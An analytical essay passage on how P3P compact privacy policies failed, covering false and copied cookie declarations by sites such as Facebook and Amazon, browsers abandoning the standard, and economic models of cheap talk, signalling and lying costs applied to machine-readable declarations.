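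Even a careful publisher could end up with a false declaration by copying one. In January 2004 Curtis Lacy described writing a policy with IBM's P3P editor, putting the files in the right place and running them through a checker, which rated the policy satisfactory at every Internet Explorer privacy level. The browser still would not set his cookies, so he sent the O'Reilly string instead, and the cookies worked. Lacy called the string "bogus" and the solution unsatisfactory because the string might bear no relation to a site's real policy. His own site used data only for its own business and did not share it, so the string declared more sharing than took place.

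There is a little evidence that a warning could help. Someone who answered a question about blocked cookies on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, warned readers that false tokens amounted to lying to their users and that the example in the answer might not suit their sites. Leon and colleagues did not find the example string anywhere in their data and credited the warning. This is a single case, and other popular answers may have been easier to find.

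Leon and colleagues expected that companies would have had a reason to correct malformed policies if browsers had rejected them. Jules Polonetsky, by then at the Future of Privacy Forum, also thought people would have worked harder if a wrong policy had got their cookies blocked. But the O'Reilly string would have passed such a check because it contains no format errors, and Leon and colleagues acknowledged that stricter checks might produce more of the errors that programs cannot detect. Microsoft later added a check to Internet Explorer 10 and 11, off by default, that rejected policies containing unknown tokens. As Lawrence described it, this check would not have caught `CAO PSA OUR` either, since all three tokens are real.

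### Facebook and Amazon

Copying does not explain the strings sent by the largest sites, which could afford lawyers and engineers. When Leon and colleagues did preliminary work in 2009, Facebook's entire compact policy was the word `HONK`. By August 2010 it was `DSP LAW`. `DSP` and `LAW` are real tokens, but they mean only that there is a way to resolve privacy disputes and that the company's privacy policy refers to a law that may determine the remedy. Neither describes how the site handles data. Facebook told users in its plain-language policy that it used cookies for advertising, among other purposes, and kept them for an extended period.

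Amazon sent `AMZN`, and the film database IMDb sent `IMDB`. Leon and colleagues thought that both sites used these strings only to avoid the filter, and that Facebook was probably doing the same. It is hard to see another explanation, because a programmer who misread the standard might use the wrong token for email addresses but would not write `HONK`.

Both companies changed their strings after the study. Cranor noticed that Facebook had replaced its tokens with an English sentence saying it had no P3P policy, followed by a link. On the linked page, Facebook explained that W3C had suspended work on the standard and that most modern browsers did not fully support it. Google sent a similar sentence, which led to a public dispute with Microsoft in 2012. Few people ever see a compact policy, so few would have learned from these sentences that there was no policy. The browser discarded the words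 as unknown tokens and accepted the cookie, as it had done with `HONK`.

Amazon switched to a compact policy that appeared valid. Instead of the required full policy, it published a note explaining that the compact version covered "some, but not all" of its practices and that the "binary limitations" of P3P's code could not adequately express them. Cranor found the objection unclear and guessed that Amazon disliked having to choose among fixed answers.

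### The "just kidding" token

On 23 August 2001, before most people had installed Internet Explorer 6, Benjamin Wright (2001), an e-commerce lawyer in Dallas, suggested something like Facebook's sentence. He wrote to the P3P mailing list that compact policies could expose companies to legal liability, and proposed adding an invented token, `DSA`, to the end of a policy. The company would explain elsewhere that the token meant it disavowed any liability for the policy. Wright had read the rule about unrecognised tokens and asked whether the browser would ignore his and accept the cookie.

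By September, Wright had a website that advised administrators on using "dummy" tokens to get cookies through Internet Explorer 6 while denying that the tokens had any legal or moral meaning. He told the legal news service BNA that `DSA` was no different from the warranty disclaimers that companies routinely write, and that nobody could force P3P on a company because neither government nor industry custom had made it authoritative.

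Cranor, who chaired the working group, told him that the idea violated the standard. P3P let publishers define new terms, but any term that software had to understand to interpret the rest of a policy was a "mandatory extension", and a policy with one could not have a compact version. In September, Cranor (2001) argued that a token that cancelled all the others was clearly mandatory.

In December 2001 the programmer Hal Finney asked the working group whether Wright's concern was legitimate and what would happen to P3P if such codes became common. Cranor (2001) replied that the extra token basically meant "just kidding", and that many people thought the FTC would probably treat its use as a deceptive practice. Cranor (2002) sent the same reply to Lyon the following January. She wrote that unknown tokens do not change a policy's meaning, so a site that sends a compact policy is still making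 a statement about its practices, even if it "crosses its fingers behind its back".

Her argument works well against `DSA`, because the real tokens in front of it remain. It is harder to apply to `AMZN`, where removing the unknown token leaves nothing. What Amazon sent could be read as a declaration that it collected no data, since that is how P3P treats missing tokens, or as something other than a P3P policy, which declared nothing. The browser acted on the first reading, and a company accused of lying would prefer the second.

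### Strategy or honest mistake?

Leon and colleagues used full policies as a clue to motive. Compact policies had to have one, so a publisher who was trying to follow the standard would probably have written one, while a publisher who only wanted to get a cookie accepted had no need to. As noted earlier, 26.9% of error-free compact policies had a full policy behind them, against 9.9% of faulty ones. The figures vary a good deal by type of error:

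| Error in the compact policy | Policies | Share with a full policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,963 | 27% |
| Invalid tokens | 3,839 | 7% |
| Missing tokens | 6,402 | 7% |
| Marketing contact declared, but no contact details | 3,899 | 8% |
| Analysis of identified individuals declared, but no identifying data | 3,977 | 15% |
| Telemarketing declared, but no telephone numbers | 340 | 31% |
| "Nothing identifiable" declared alongside identifiable data | 366 | 35% |
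| Decisions about identified individuals declared, but no identifying data | 1,059 | 40% |

Publishers who made the last three errors were more likely to have a full policy than those who made no errors. Leon and colleagues concluded that many who made these errors were trying to comply in good faith but had misunderstood the tokens. They saw the low rate of full policies among publishers with invalid or missing tokens as some evidence that those publishers were trying to avoid cookie blocking.

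That evidence is weaker than it looks for invalid tokens. The hosting service Tripod accounted for 2,575 of the faulty policies. Its policy had invalid tokens, and the researchers found no full policy to accompany it. If this was true of every faulty Tripod site, about 20% of the other policies with invalid tokens had a full policy. The overall gap remains after a similar adjustment that leaves out Tripod and the two copied strings, with about 34% of error-free policies and 18% of faulty ones having a full policy.

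Developers could also easily use some invalid tokens by mistake. Leon and colleagues found several policies with CUS, a token for customising a site that had appeared in early drafts of the standard. A W3C clarification (2001) still used it in an example on 9 August, a few weeks before Internet Explorer 6 came out. Microsoft included CUS in its list of the tokens its browser supported, along with CURa, the harmless error that Leon and colleagues left out of their count. A developer who relied on that list would not have known these tokens were invalid. Microsoft's own website, one of the few very popular sites with a full policy, used CUSo.

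The lack of a full policy does not prove an intention to mislead, either. A programmer who pasted in a line from a support page may never have learned that full policies existed. In October 2001 David Medine, a former FTC lawyer, predicted to BNA that a company's technical staff would treat P3P code as a technical problem and try to solve it without asking the legal department what the company's privacy policy was. Nine years later Polonetsky described the same thing to Carson. In his account, a webmaster replaced broken code with working code and, without realising it, in effect wrote the company a new privacy policy.

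Leon and colleagues judged that most of the errors came from administrators who wrote policies to get past the filter without considering whether they were accurate. That is probably right, but these administrators had quite different attitudes. Whoever chose `HONK` for Facebook must have known that it was meaningless. Most of the people who copied `CAO PSA OUR` probably did not think of it as a statement about privacy, but that did not make their declarations more reliable.

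### When an accurate policy looked worse than the truth

Companies also complained that they could not describe their practices accurately in the compact format. A compact policy merged a site's separate statements into one list, so even an honestly written policy could overstate what the site did, and the browser's filter could then block its cookies.

A shop might keep customers' email addresses to send them receipts, and separately give a partner company anonymous figures on which pages people visit. The merged list would include ONL for the email addresses and SAM for the sharing, without showing that only the anonymous data is shared. Under the rule Lyon described, Internet Explorer would reject the shop's third-party cookie unless visitors could choose whether to allow the sharing, even though the shop never shares an email address.

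Lawyers disliked the format's lack of exceptions. Medine pointed out that a site that shared data 10% of the time might have to tell visitors simply that it shared data. Three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Wright gave BNA the example of a company that normally shared nothing but would give all its data to the FBI after a major terrorist attack. On the mailing list, Wright called the arrangement a trap. He argued that an honest administrator who needed to define a new term to describe her site accurately could not use a compact policy, and that without one the browser would block her cookies. It seemed to him that she had to publish an inaccurate policy to keep the cookies working. Cranor replied that, by default, the browser blocked cookies without a compact policy only if they were third-party cookies. Most ordinary websites therefore avoided the trap, but advertising networks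 and sites that worked inside other companies' pages did not.

Cranor acknowledged that the format had real limits. In 2012 she thought that Internet Explorer would probably block Facebook's third-party cookies if the company translated its actual privacy policy into compact form, for two reasons. Merging might overstate what Facebook did with data, and Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking, the kind of practice the filter was supposed to catch. A more expressive format would have fixed only the overstatement.

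The format also does not explain why so many publishers sent strings unrelated to their practices. A company worried about overstating its data use could have corrected the impression by publishing an accurate full policy, but most sites with compact policies did not publish one. Amazon complained about P3P's limitations, yet within months of researchers publicising `AMZN`, it wrote a compact policy that appeared valid.

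## Why did browsers stop enforcing P3P?

By 2010, Internet Explorer was the only major browser that acted on compact policies. Safari and Chrome never supported P3P, and Netscape and Mozilla tried it for a few years and dropped it. Microsoft kept its filter until Windows 10, but never changed the default that let through meaningless strings, such as the `AMZN` that Amazon was still sending in 2010.

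### Netscape and Mozilla

Netscape 7, released in 2002, had a modest form of cookie control. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Netscape 7 Notification*, it displayed a warning when a cookie had no compact policy or one that did not match the user's preferences. Netscape shared much of its code with Mozilla, whose developers argued in public, so their bug reports are a fairly good record of how far P3P progressed.

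Mozilla's developers promised to include the standard on their project page, *The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P)*. Tom Lendacky of IBM had contributed a first version, based on a draft from September 2000. In February 2002 the developers replaced it with new code, which at first was to cover only compact policies and a policy viewer.

The next month a user complained that the option to accept cookies "based on privacy levels" had vanished from the latest test version. The reply in Mozilla's *"Enable Cookies based on privacy levels" missing in Cookies prefs panel* was that the option had never worked. The browser had collected users' preferences, but the developers had left out the part that read compact policies, so the cookie code made up a policy and acted on that. The developer responsible, who had now hidden the option, joked that he had done a great job of "fooling you into thinking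 that I was protecting your privacy".

Mozilla's managers refused a request to switch on the missing part, and for a while only Netscape's own version had the up-to-date P3P code. The settings returned in Mozilla's test versions of March 2003, this time with working code. P3P then became Mozilla's default way of handling cookies, which a programmer complained about in the discussion of Mozilla's *Bug 225298*.

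Nobody maintained Mozilla's P3P code after 2003, and its new browser, Firefox, did not use it. When a user asked for P3P in Firefox, a developer answered, in Mozilla's *implement p3p in Firefox*, that any standard relying on "the honour system" seemed to him of dubious benefit. A contributor called rigo, probably Rigo Wenning of W3C, objected that most Western countries had legal penalties for lying in a privacy policy, and that without a declared policy nobody could compare a company's intentions with its conduct. But the developer's main point was that nobody wanted to maintain the code, and the contributor looked for a volunteer without success.

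Mozilla's developers deleted its P3P code in 2007. The only substantive objection in Mozilla's *Remove extensions/p3p from the tree* came from an employee of Tacoda, an advertising network. He had heard estimates that up to 90% of online advertisements involved a P3P compact policy, and he argued that P3P was the only way to tell harmless third-party cookies, such as those that count visitors, from cookies that linked a person's browsing to their identity. He did not offer to maintain the code.

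Some later accounts credit Firefox with more than this. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a 2011 history of privacy self-regulation, states that Firefox gave P3P some support, but it cites the project page with the old promise. One of the developers discussing the deletion, who was in a better position to know, wrote that Firefox did not use P3P.

### The end of the W3C group

W3C's P3P working group had closed a few months earlier. On 27 October 2006 Cranor, its chair, asked members to approve a last publication. She wrote that interest had dwindled as companies turned to other priorities, and that W3C's management had recommended closing the group. After nearly ten years of chairing P3P groups, she said, the decision came "almost as a relief". The revised standard, P3P 1.1, was finished and ready for browsers to adopt.

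W3C gave two further reasons. In the closure announcement of 22 November, Lesch (2006) blamed the lack of momentum on a change in "the privacy landscape" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The page of a successor group, W3C's *PLING*, cites insufficient support for P3P 1.1 from browser makers.

The first of these reasons looks odd, because the attacks came seven months before W3C published P3P 1.0, and the group kept working for another five years. Lesch may have meant that privacy legislation had become less likely in the United States. If so, companies that had backed P3P as an alternative to legislation had less reason to spend money on it, which would fit Cranor's account.

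### Microsoft against Google, February 2012

The dispute began with Safari, Apple's browser, which did not use declarations. According to the digital rights group EFF, it rejected cookies from any third party the user had not visited or interacted with. In mid-February 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had bypassed this restriction. Cubrilovic's *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls* described the method as a hidden frame containing a form that submitted itself, which Safari treated as an action by the user. Google said it had set the advertising cookies inadvertently.

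Microsoft took the opportunity to promote Internet Explorer, which Ryan Gavin, one of its general managers, recommended as "the browser that respects your privacy", quoted in WBAA's *Google Is Dodging Internet Explorer's Privacy Protections (So Is Facebook)* (2012). On 20 February Dean Hachamovitch, the vice president in charge of Internet Explorer, accused Google of evading that browser's protections too. In Microsoft's *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings* he reproduced what Google sent in place of a compact policy, a sentence beginning "This is not a P3P policy!" and ending with a link. Internet Explorer accepted the cookie, as it had with `HONK`. Hachamovitch asked Google to commit to honouring P3P in all browsers.

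He defended the browser by quoting the standard's rule about unrecognised tokens. This defence was incomplete because Internet Explorer did not enforce the accompanying requirement for complete answers. His example of a proper policy, which Microsoft sent from its own website, contained the outdated token CUSo.

Google replied the same day. In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Whetstone called P3P a "self-declaration" protocol from 2002 that sites could not practically comply with while offering modern features. Her examples were Facebook's "Like" buttons on other companies' pages and signing in to a website with a Google account. Internet Explorer's filter broke both features because they rely on third-party cookies.

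Whetstone, who ran Google's communications and policy, also argued that the system was "widely non-operational". She cited the faulty policies that Leon and colleagues had counted in 2010, the presence of Microsoft's own live.com and msn.com among the offenders, and a Microsoft support page that recommended an invalid policy. These were fair points against Microsoft, but she overstated the evidence from TRUSTe, a certification company. She wrote that TRUSTe had confirmed that most of its sites were not using valid policies. The passage she quoted was that fewer than 12% of them had a compact policy at all, and the sites without one had not misled anybody.

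Outside critics mostly criticized Microsoft. In *Microsoft newly attacks Google cookie policies, but history reveals otherwise!* (2012), the privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein called Microsoft's complaint "disingenuous at best", since the *New York Times* had covered the flaw in 2010. Whetstone quoted the privacy researcher Chris Soghoian, who pointed out that Facebook and Amazon had used the loophole and "MS did nothing". TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft accuses Google of circumventing IE privacy policies* reported that Cranor had also alerted Microsoft in 2010.

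Cubrilovic noted that Hachamovitch had not mentioned Facebook, whose header was much like Google's, and said sceptics might link the omission to Microsoft's stake in Facebook. He also searched an archive of the 10,000 most visited sites and found that almost 500 sent invalid policies.

Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies* reports that the UK's data protection regulator asked Google whether the cookies complied with UK law, which required users' consent.

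### What Microsoft changed

Hachamovitch had said that Microsoft was investigating whether to ignore the standard and block cookies with unrecognised tokens. This led to the strict check in Internet Explorer 10 and 11, but users had to turn it on in the "Advanced" tab of the settings, and those who did not were as exposed as before. In October 2013, twenty months after the dispute, Eric Lawrence's post on a Microsoft blog still gave Facebook and Google-owned YouTube as examples of sites evading the filter.

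Microsoft then dropped P3P in Windows 10, released in 2015. Langa (2016), in *Should I turn on Internet Explorer's 'Enable Strict P3P Validation' option?*, noted that his copy of Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 10 no longer had the strict option. He told readers not to worry about the missing option, because few websites still used the code.

Microsoft may have had a commercial reason to leave the check off, because enforcing it could have driven users to other browsers. If Internet Explorer had enforced valid policies by default, "Like" buttons and Google sign-in would have stopped working there but not in Chrome or Firefox. Something similar had happened on a small scale ten years earlier. A developer of SPIP, a free publishing system, wrote in Mozilla's *[P3P] Implement 100% Support for W3C P3P Platform for Privacy Preferences* that when Internet Explorer 6 refused the system's login cookies,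 his team advised people to switch to Mozilla.

### Competing explanations

Wenning blamed the browser makers, telling the legal news service Out-Law (2009), "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure." He thought sites had supplied plenty of information and browsers had shown users almost none of it. This fits what happened at Mozilla and the closure of the W3C group in 2006, but it fits the false declarations less well. Benjamin Wright was advertising his "dummy" tokens in September 2001 and the O'Reilly string appeared in June 2002, when Netscape was still adding P3P and more browsers might have followed. Better displays would also have shown statements like Wachovia's to more people. Causation also ran partly the other way, since one reason Mozilla's developers gave for staying out was that nobody could rely on what sites declared.

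The dates are a bigger problem for Google's explanation that the code could not describe modern services. Whetstone herself conceded that P3P had caused little difficulty in 2002, when people were already copying false strings. Facebook was sending `HONK` in 2009, a year before it offered the "Like" button to other websites, although its sign-in service for other sites was already running. The format was limited, but an accurate description of Facebook's tracking would probably have failed the filter even in a more expressive format.

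Cranor thought the problem was that nobody punished false policies. She wrote in February 2012 that companies had discovered they could lie in them "and nobody bothers to do anything about it". No regulator ever acted against a false P3P policy, which explains well why the false strings lasted. The lack of enforcement doesn't explain why Mozilla in particular gave up, though legal penalties would have given Wenning a better answer to the remark about the honour system. Cranor added that if companies thought P3P was dead, they could have asked Microsoft to remove it or standards bodies to declare it dead. She suspected that nobody wanted to because doing so might cast doubt on self-regulation, but indifference would also explain why nobody asked.

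The World Privacy Forum treated P3P as another voluntary scheme that failed because it had no means of enforcement. It did acknowledge differences, such as the involvement of consumer groups and the legal duty on US federal agencies. The surge in adoption among government sites supports the Forum's argument. But P3P was not entirely voluntary, because Microsoft's filter gave advertising networks little choice about sending a compact policy, though they could still choose whether it was true. Apple's decision to block third-party cookies in Safari was also voluntary, and it protected people better because it did not depend on the honesty of the companies whose cookies it blocked.

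Cranor best explains the false declarations, and Wenning best explains why other browsers did not enforce P3P. Together, their accounts explain why Microsoft, acting alone, had so little to gain from fixing its filter.

### Blocking whatever the site declares

In 2012, Microsoft itself recommended no longer depending on P3P. Hachamovitch directed users to Tracking Protection, an Internet Explorer 9 feature that blocked requests to servers on a list. He reasoned that if the browser never sends a tracker a request, the tracker cannot use cookies or anything else, whatever it declares.

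Early cookie blocking had gaps. Google used a hidden form to get around Safari's blocking, and Lawrence pointed out in 2013 that Safari stopped third parties from setting new cookies but still sent them existing ones. A social network that someone had visited directly could therefore track that person on every page that carried its button. Apple could fix these gaps in its own software, whereas P3P's problem was in statements that other companies wrote.

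Safari has blocked all cross-site cookies since 2020. *Blocking Identity Resolution Infrastructure* (October 2026), by WebKit, the team behind Safari's engine, describes how trackers then began identifying people by their email addresses. When a visitor types an address to log in or subscribe to a newsletter, a third party's code on the page copies it to that company's server, which returns an identifier permanently linked to the address. Most people keep the same address for years, so the company can match them across sites and devices. Safari now refuses by default to contact the domains that provide this service. Apple has to decide which domains those are, so users are trusting Apple's judgement instead of the trackers' declarations.

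Firefox and Chrome treat third-party cookies differently. Firefox usually accepts them but stores them separately for each site the user visits, which Mozilla's *Privacy Capabilities Overview* calls dynamic partitioning. With these cookies, an advertising network can recognise a returning reader on one newspaper's site but cannot tell that she also reads another.

Chrome still accepts third-party cookies by default, except in Incognito, its private mode. In April 2025 Google dropped a planned prompt that would have asked users about them (*Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). That October it announced that it would retire most of the tools it had been developing to let advertisers manage without these cookies (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). InternetUA's October 2026 guide, *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати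 сторонні cookie*, still showed readers where to turn on blocking in Chrome's settings. Google earns its money mostly from advertising and Apple mostly from devices, which probably helps explain why their browsers treat these cookies differently.

Blocking does not do everything P3P was meant to do. It treats a cookie that counts visitors much like one that builds a profile, as the Tacoda employee had feared. It also works only on practices that pass through the user's browser. It cannot stop a shop from selling the address a customer typed into an order form, a practice that a full P3P policy was supposed to disclose. Similarly, a loan applicant's software could not make a bank carry out the staff reviews the bank had declared.

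## When does a declaration tell its reader anything?

A loan applicant who reads that a bank's staff review every refusal has to decide how far to believe the bank. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. In their models, a receiver has to act without information that a sender has, and the sender may gain by misleading the receiver. These models explain much of what happened to P3P and suggest what would have made its declarations worth reading.

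### Messages that cost nothing

A message is cheap talk if sending it has no direct downside for the sender, it binds no one and no one can check it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk*, a largely non-technical survey, that such a message is not necessarily worthless, even though a liar can send it as easily as an honest person.

In their example, a company called Rayco is hiring a worker called Sally. Rayco wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability, and Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. The table gives the payoffs in two versions of the example.

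| Sally's ability | Job she gets | Rayco's payoff | Sally's payoff if the wrong job makes her miserable | Sally's payoff if the demanding job pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demanding | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | Undemanding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Demanding | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low | Undemanding | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the wrong job would make Sally miserable, she does best by telling the truth about her ability, and Rayco can safely believe her. But if the demanding job pays enough that she would want it even with low ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing by asking.

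Communication can fail even when both sides want the same thing. If Rayco ignores everything Sally tells it, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she chooses them at random, Rayco is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie. P3P gave websites and browsers a shared language, but many websites still had a reason to lie.

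Interests often overlap only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which founded this line of work, showed that the sender then reports, in effect, only a range that contains the truth. Suppose that a bank reviews some percentage of its refusals, that applicants think every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely, and that the bank would like them to believe a figure 10 points above the real one. Applicants would not believe an exact figure, because the bank would inflate it. But the bank can credibly report "under 30" or "30 or more", and applicants will guess the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A bank that reviews 25% would like them to think 35%, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports the lower range. The dividing line has to be at 30 because a bank at exactly 30 would like applicants to think 40, halfway between the two guesses.

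If the bank wanted to exaggerate by 5 points, it could credibly use narrower ranges, but if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would work and its report would be uninformative. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that messages can be more informative when the parties' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in one of their proofs, and the theorem still holds.

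Internet Explorer's cookie filter was close to the worst case for informative declarations, because a site always wanted the browser to accept its cookie. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes a standard case with no informative equilibrium, in which the sender always wants the same one of two actions. A reader who understood this would ignore the declarations, which is roughly what the makers of Safari and Chrome did. Internet Explorer kept taking them at face value, so sites could still get cookies accepted by making false declarations.

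Some declarations about AI should be believable without any checking. A company that lists the languages its customer-service chatbot handles has little reason to lie, because customers misled by a false list would complain. Many usage requests are also fairly believable as statements of what the publisher wants. A newspaper that asks AI companies not to train on its articles probably does not want them to, though it might also be opening a negotiation over a licence fee. The bank's declaration is harder to believe without checking, because a bank would want applicants to think it reviews everything even if it did no reviews.

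### Signals that cost dishonest senders more

One remedy is to look at what senders do instead of what they claim. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell productive workers from unproductive ones but can see how much education they have. In its example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are each worth 2. Education adds nothing to their output. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, perhaps because the more productive worker finds studying easier.

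Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1 in pay, so she gets no education. A more productive worker would spend 0.75 to gain 1, so she gets exactly 1.5 units. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would also separate the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

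Such signals can leave both groups worse off. If the groups were equally large and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the education threshold at 1.5, the more productive workers end up with 1.25 after paying for their education, and the less productive with 1.

Compact policies failed Spence's condition because a false one took a programmer a few minutes, whereas an accurate one required somebody to find out what the company did with its data. Full policies were slightly better signals, probably because Internet Explorer did not reward sites for having one. If the browser had started to require full policies, programmers would have copied those too.

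A bank could meet Spence's condition by putting the reviewer's name and telephone number on every refusal letter. This costs little for a bank that already has reviewers, but a bank without any would have to hire people to answer the telephone, and they would need to know something about each case.

### Facts that readers can check

Another remedy is to declare things that the reader can verify. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 and knows how many are in each. He need not reveal the number, but he cannot lie about it, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word.

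If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and discloses the exact number, even when it is low. In *Good News and Bad News* (discussion paper 1979, journal article 1981), Milgrom similarly concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. On this reasoning, a law that compels disclosure adds little once a law against lying works.

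P3P software treated silence as a denial, so a site that left a question unanswered got the most favourable possible reading. Grossman's buyer would instead have assumed the least favourable answer to every question that Amazon's `AMZN` left open, and blocked the cookie. She would also have blocked Microsoft's incomplete `CAO PSA OUR`. But this rule would not have caught the O'Reilly string, which answered every question. Assuming the worst about unanswered questions works only if the answers given are true, and the browser had no way to check them.

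Silence also has innocent causes. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco will pay her more if it has to rely on her to choose. She keeps quiet to protect her salary, so Rayco can't infer from her silence which task is better. A company might likewise say nothing about how its AI system works because competitors would copy it, and a small firm may never have heard of the format. In 2006 only about 3.5% of the 100,000 most visited websites had a full P3P policy, so a browser that treated silence as a sign of bad privacy practices would have flagged nearly all of them.

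Grossman also considered qualities that are too expensive to verify. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so a full warranty against breakdowns makes the seller's claim about quality believable. Buyers may conclude that a seller who offers less is hiding something. The bank might promise to pay $200 to any refused applicant who asks for the reviewer's written reasons and does not get them within a week. That promise would be expensive for a bank with no reviewers, and the applicant would only need to check her post. The reasons could still be perfunctory or written by another AI system, so the promise would cover only part of the bank's declaration.

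None of this works when a claim is vague. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify this, because "best" has no definite meaning. Most prose policies contain claims like this, and a fixed format can help by forcing publishers to be specific.

### When lying pays

Most declarations fall between cheap talk and statements that nobody could get away with falsifying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle ground. The sender's true quality is a number t between 0 and 1. Claiming to be t′ reduces the sender's payoff by k × C(t′, t), where C grows at an increasing rate as the claim moves away from the truth and k scales the loss. When k is zero, the model becomes Crawford and Sobel's. When k is very large, senders tell something close to the truth. The loss can come from random audits with penalties,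 from the work of falsifying records, or from a dislike of lying, which experiments suggest many people have.

Between these extremes, almost every sender exaggerates, and receivers know it. Suppose applicants subtract 10 points from whatever review rate a bank declares. A bank that reviews 70% of its refusals then has to declare 80% for applicants to infer the true rate. If it declared 70%, they would assume 60%. Because no bank can declare more than 100%, banks that review anything from 90% to 100% of refusals all declare 100%, and readers cannot tell them apart. Kartik found some bunching of this kind at the top of the scale, however much senders stood to lose by lying. It is likely to be worse in formats that allow only "yes" or "no", where a bank that reviews most of its refusals may well choose "yes".

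For a yes-or-no declaration, the decision comes down to a simple rule. A publisher that thinks only of money will lie if

gain from being believed > chance of detection × cost if detected.

If a false declaration would bring a bank $60,000 in extra business, and being caught would cost it $400,000 in penalties and lost customers, the bank can expect to profit from lying whenever the chance of detection is below 15%.

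P3P did not deter false declarations because sites lost almost nothing when they were caught. Anyone who looked at the code that Facebook's server sent could see that `HONK` was meaningless, so strings like that were easy to detect. But no regulator ever penalised a false P3P policy, so better detection alone would have changed little.

Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less than the theory predicts, so the rule overstates lying. But it misses false declarations that publishers make by mistake. All these models assume that the sender knows the truth and understands the message, and P3P's publishers often met neither condition. Wachovia did not know about its file, and some programmers pasted in a string to fix a broken page, so a dislike of lying could not restrain them. A penalty can still reduce such mistakes, but only if publishers know about it and it makes them check their files.

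### How far to believe a declaration

The probability that a favourable declaration is true depends on how many publishers follow the practice it describes and how many of the others falsely claim to.

Suppose half of all banks have staff review every refusal, and all of these banks declare it. A share q of the other banks falsely declare the same. Out of 200 banks, 100 make a true declaration and 100q make a false one, so the chance that a given declaration is true is 100 / (100 + 100q), or 1/(1 + q). If every bank without reviews lies, q is 1 and the chance is 50%, which is what the applicant would have thought without reading the declaration. If a fifth of them lie, the chance is 83%.

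The starting point matters as well. If only a tenth of banks review their refusals, the same amount of lying leaves the reader much less certain:

| Share of the other banks that declare falsely (q) | Chance the declaration is true if half of banks keep the practice | Chance if a tenth of banks keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 20% | 83% | 36% |
| 5% | 95% | 69% |
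| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A declaration of something rare and expensive therefore needs much stronger backing than a declaration of something most firms do anyway. A declaration is also weaker evidence when many honest firms don't publish one. If only half of the banks that review refusals publish the file, and a fifth of the others publish it falsely, the share of publishing banks that do review refusals falls from 83% to 71%.

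A bank without reviews lies if it would gain more than it expects to lose, and this rule determines q, the share of these banks that lie. Suppose their gains from a false declaration are spread evenly between nothing and $100,000, and a bank caught lying loses $400,000. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $80,000, so a fifth of them lie and readers can be 83% confident that a declaration is true. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $40,000, three-fifths lie, and confidence falls to 63%. These invented figures illustrate how a modest change in enforcement can make a large difference to honest publishers, who have no other way to make readers believe them.

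Another way to judge a system of declarations is to measure how much information its verdicts could carry. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, and only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The more lopsided the answers, the less information they can carry, because a reader could more easily guess them. If a share p of the answers are "no", each answer can carry at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits on average.

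Leon and colleagues calculated that Internet Explorer, at its default setting, would have judged 381 of the 33,139 compact policies they collected unsatisfactory. That makes p about 0.0115, so each verdict carries at most about 0.09 bits. Eleven such verdicts would carry about as much information as one from a filter that failed half the sites. By the same kind of measure, the bank's declaration carries about 0.61 bits when a fifth of the other banks lie.

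The figure of 0.09 bits is an upper limit, which the browser would have reached only if its verdicts were always right. A low limit does not show that the verdicts were wrong, because if nearly all of these sites had acceptable practices, a perfect filter would have passed nearly all of them. The conflicts that Leon and colleagues found by hand make it hard to believe that nearly all of the sites had acceptable practices, although the sites they checked were not chosen to be typical.

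The calculation also covers only the sampled sites, all of which sent a compact policy. Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies from sites that sent none, so 0.09 bits understates how much its decisions varied across the whole web. But most of that extra variation reflected whether a site had added a line to its server's responses, which had little to do with how it treated data.

### Do readers act on declarations they can see?

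Believable declarations are of little use if readers ignore them. In 1997 the technology commentator Esther Dyson, whom Cranor quotes, warned that disclosure schemes often fail because companies are too busy to adopt them and customers do not consider the information when they buy. Cranor's group used its search service, Privacy Finder, to test whether customers consider it.

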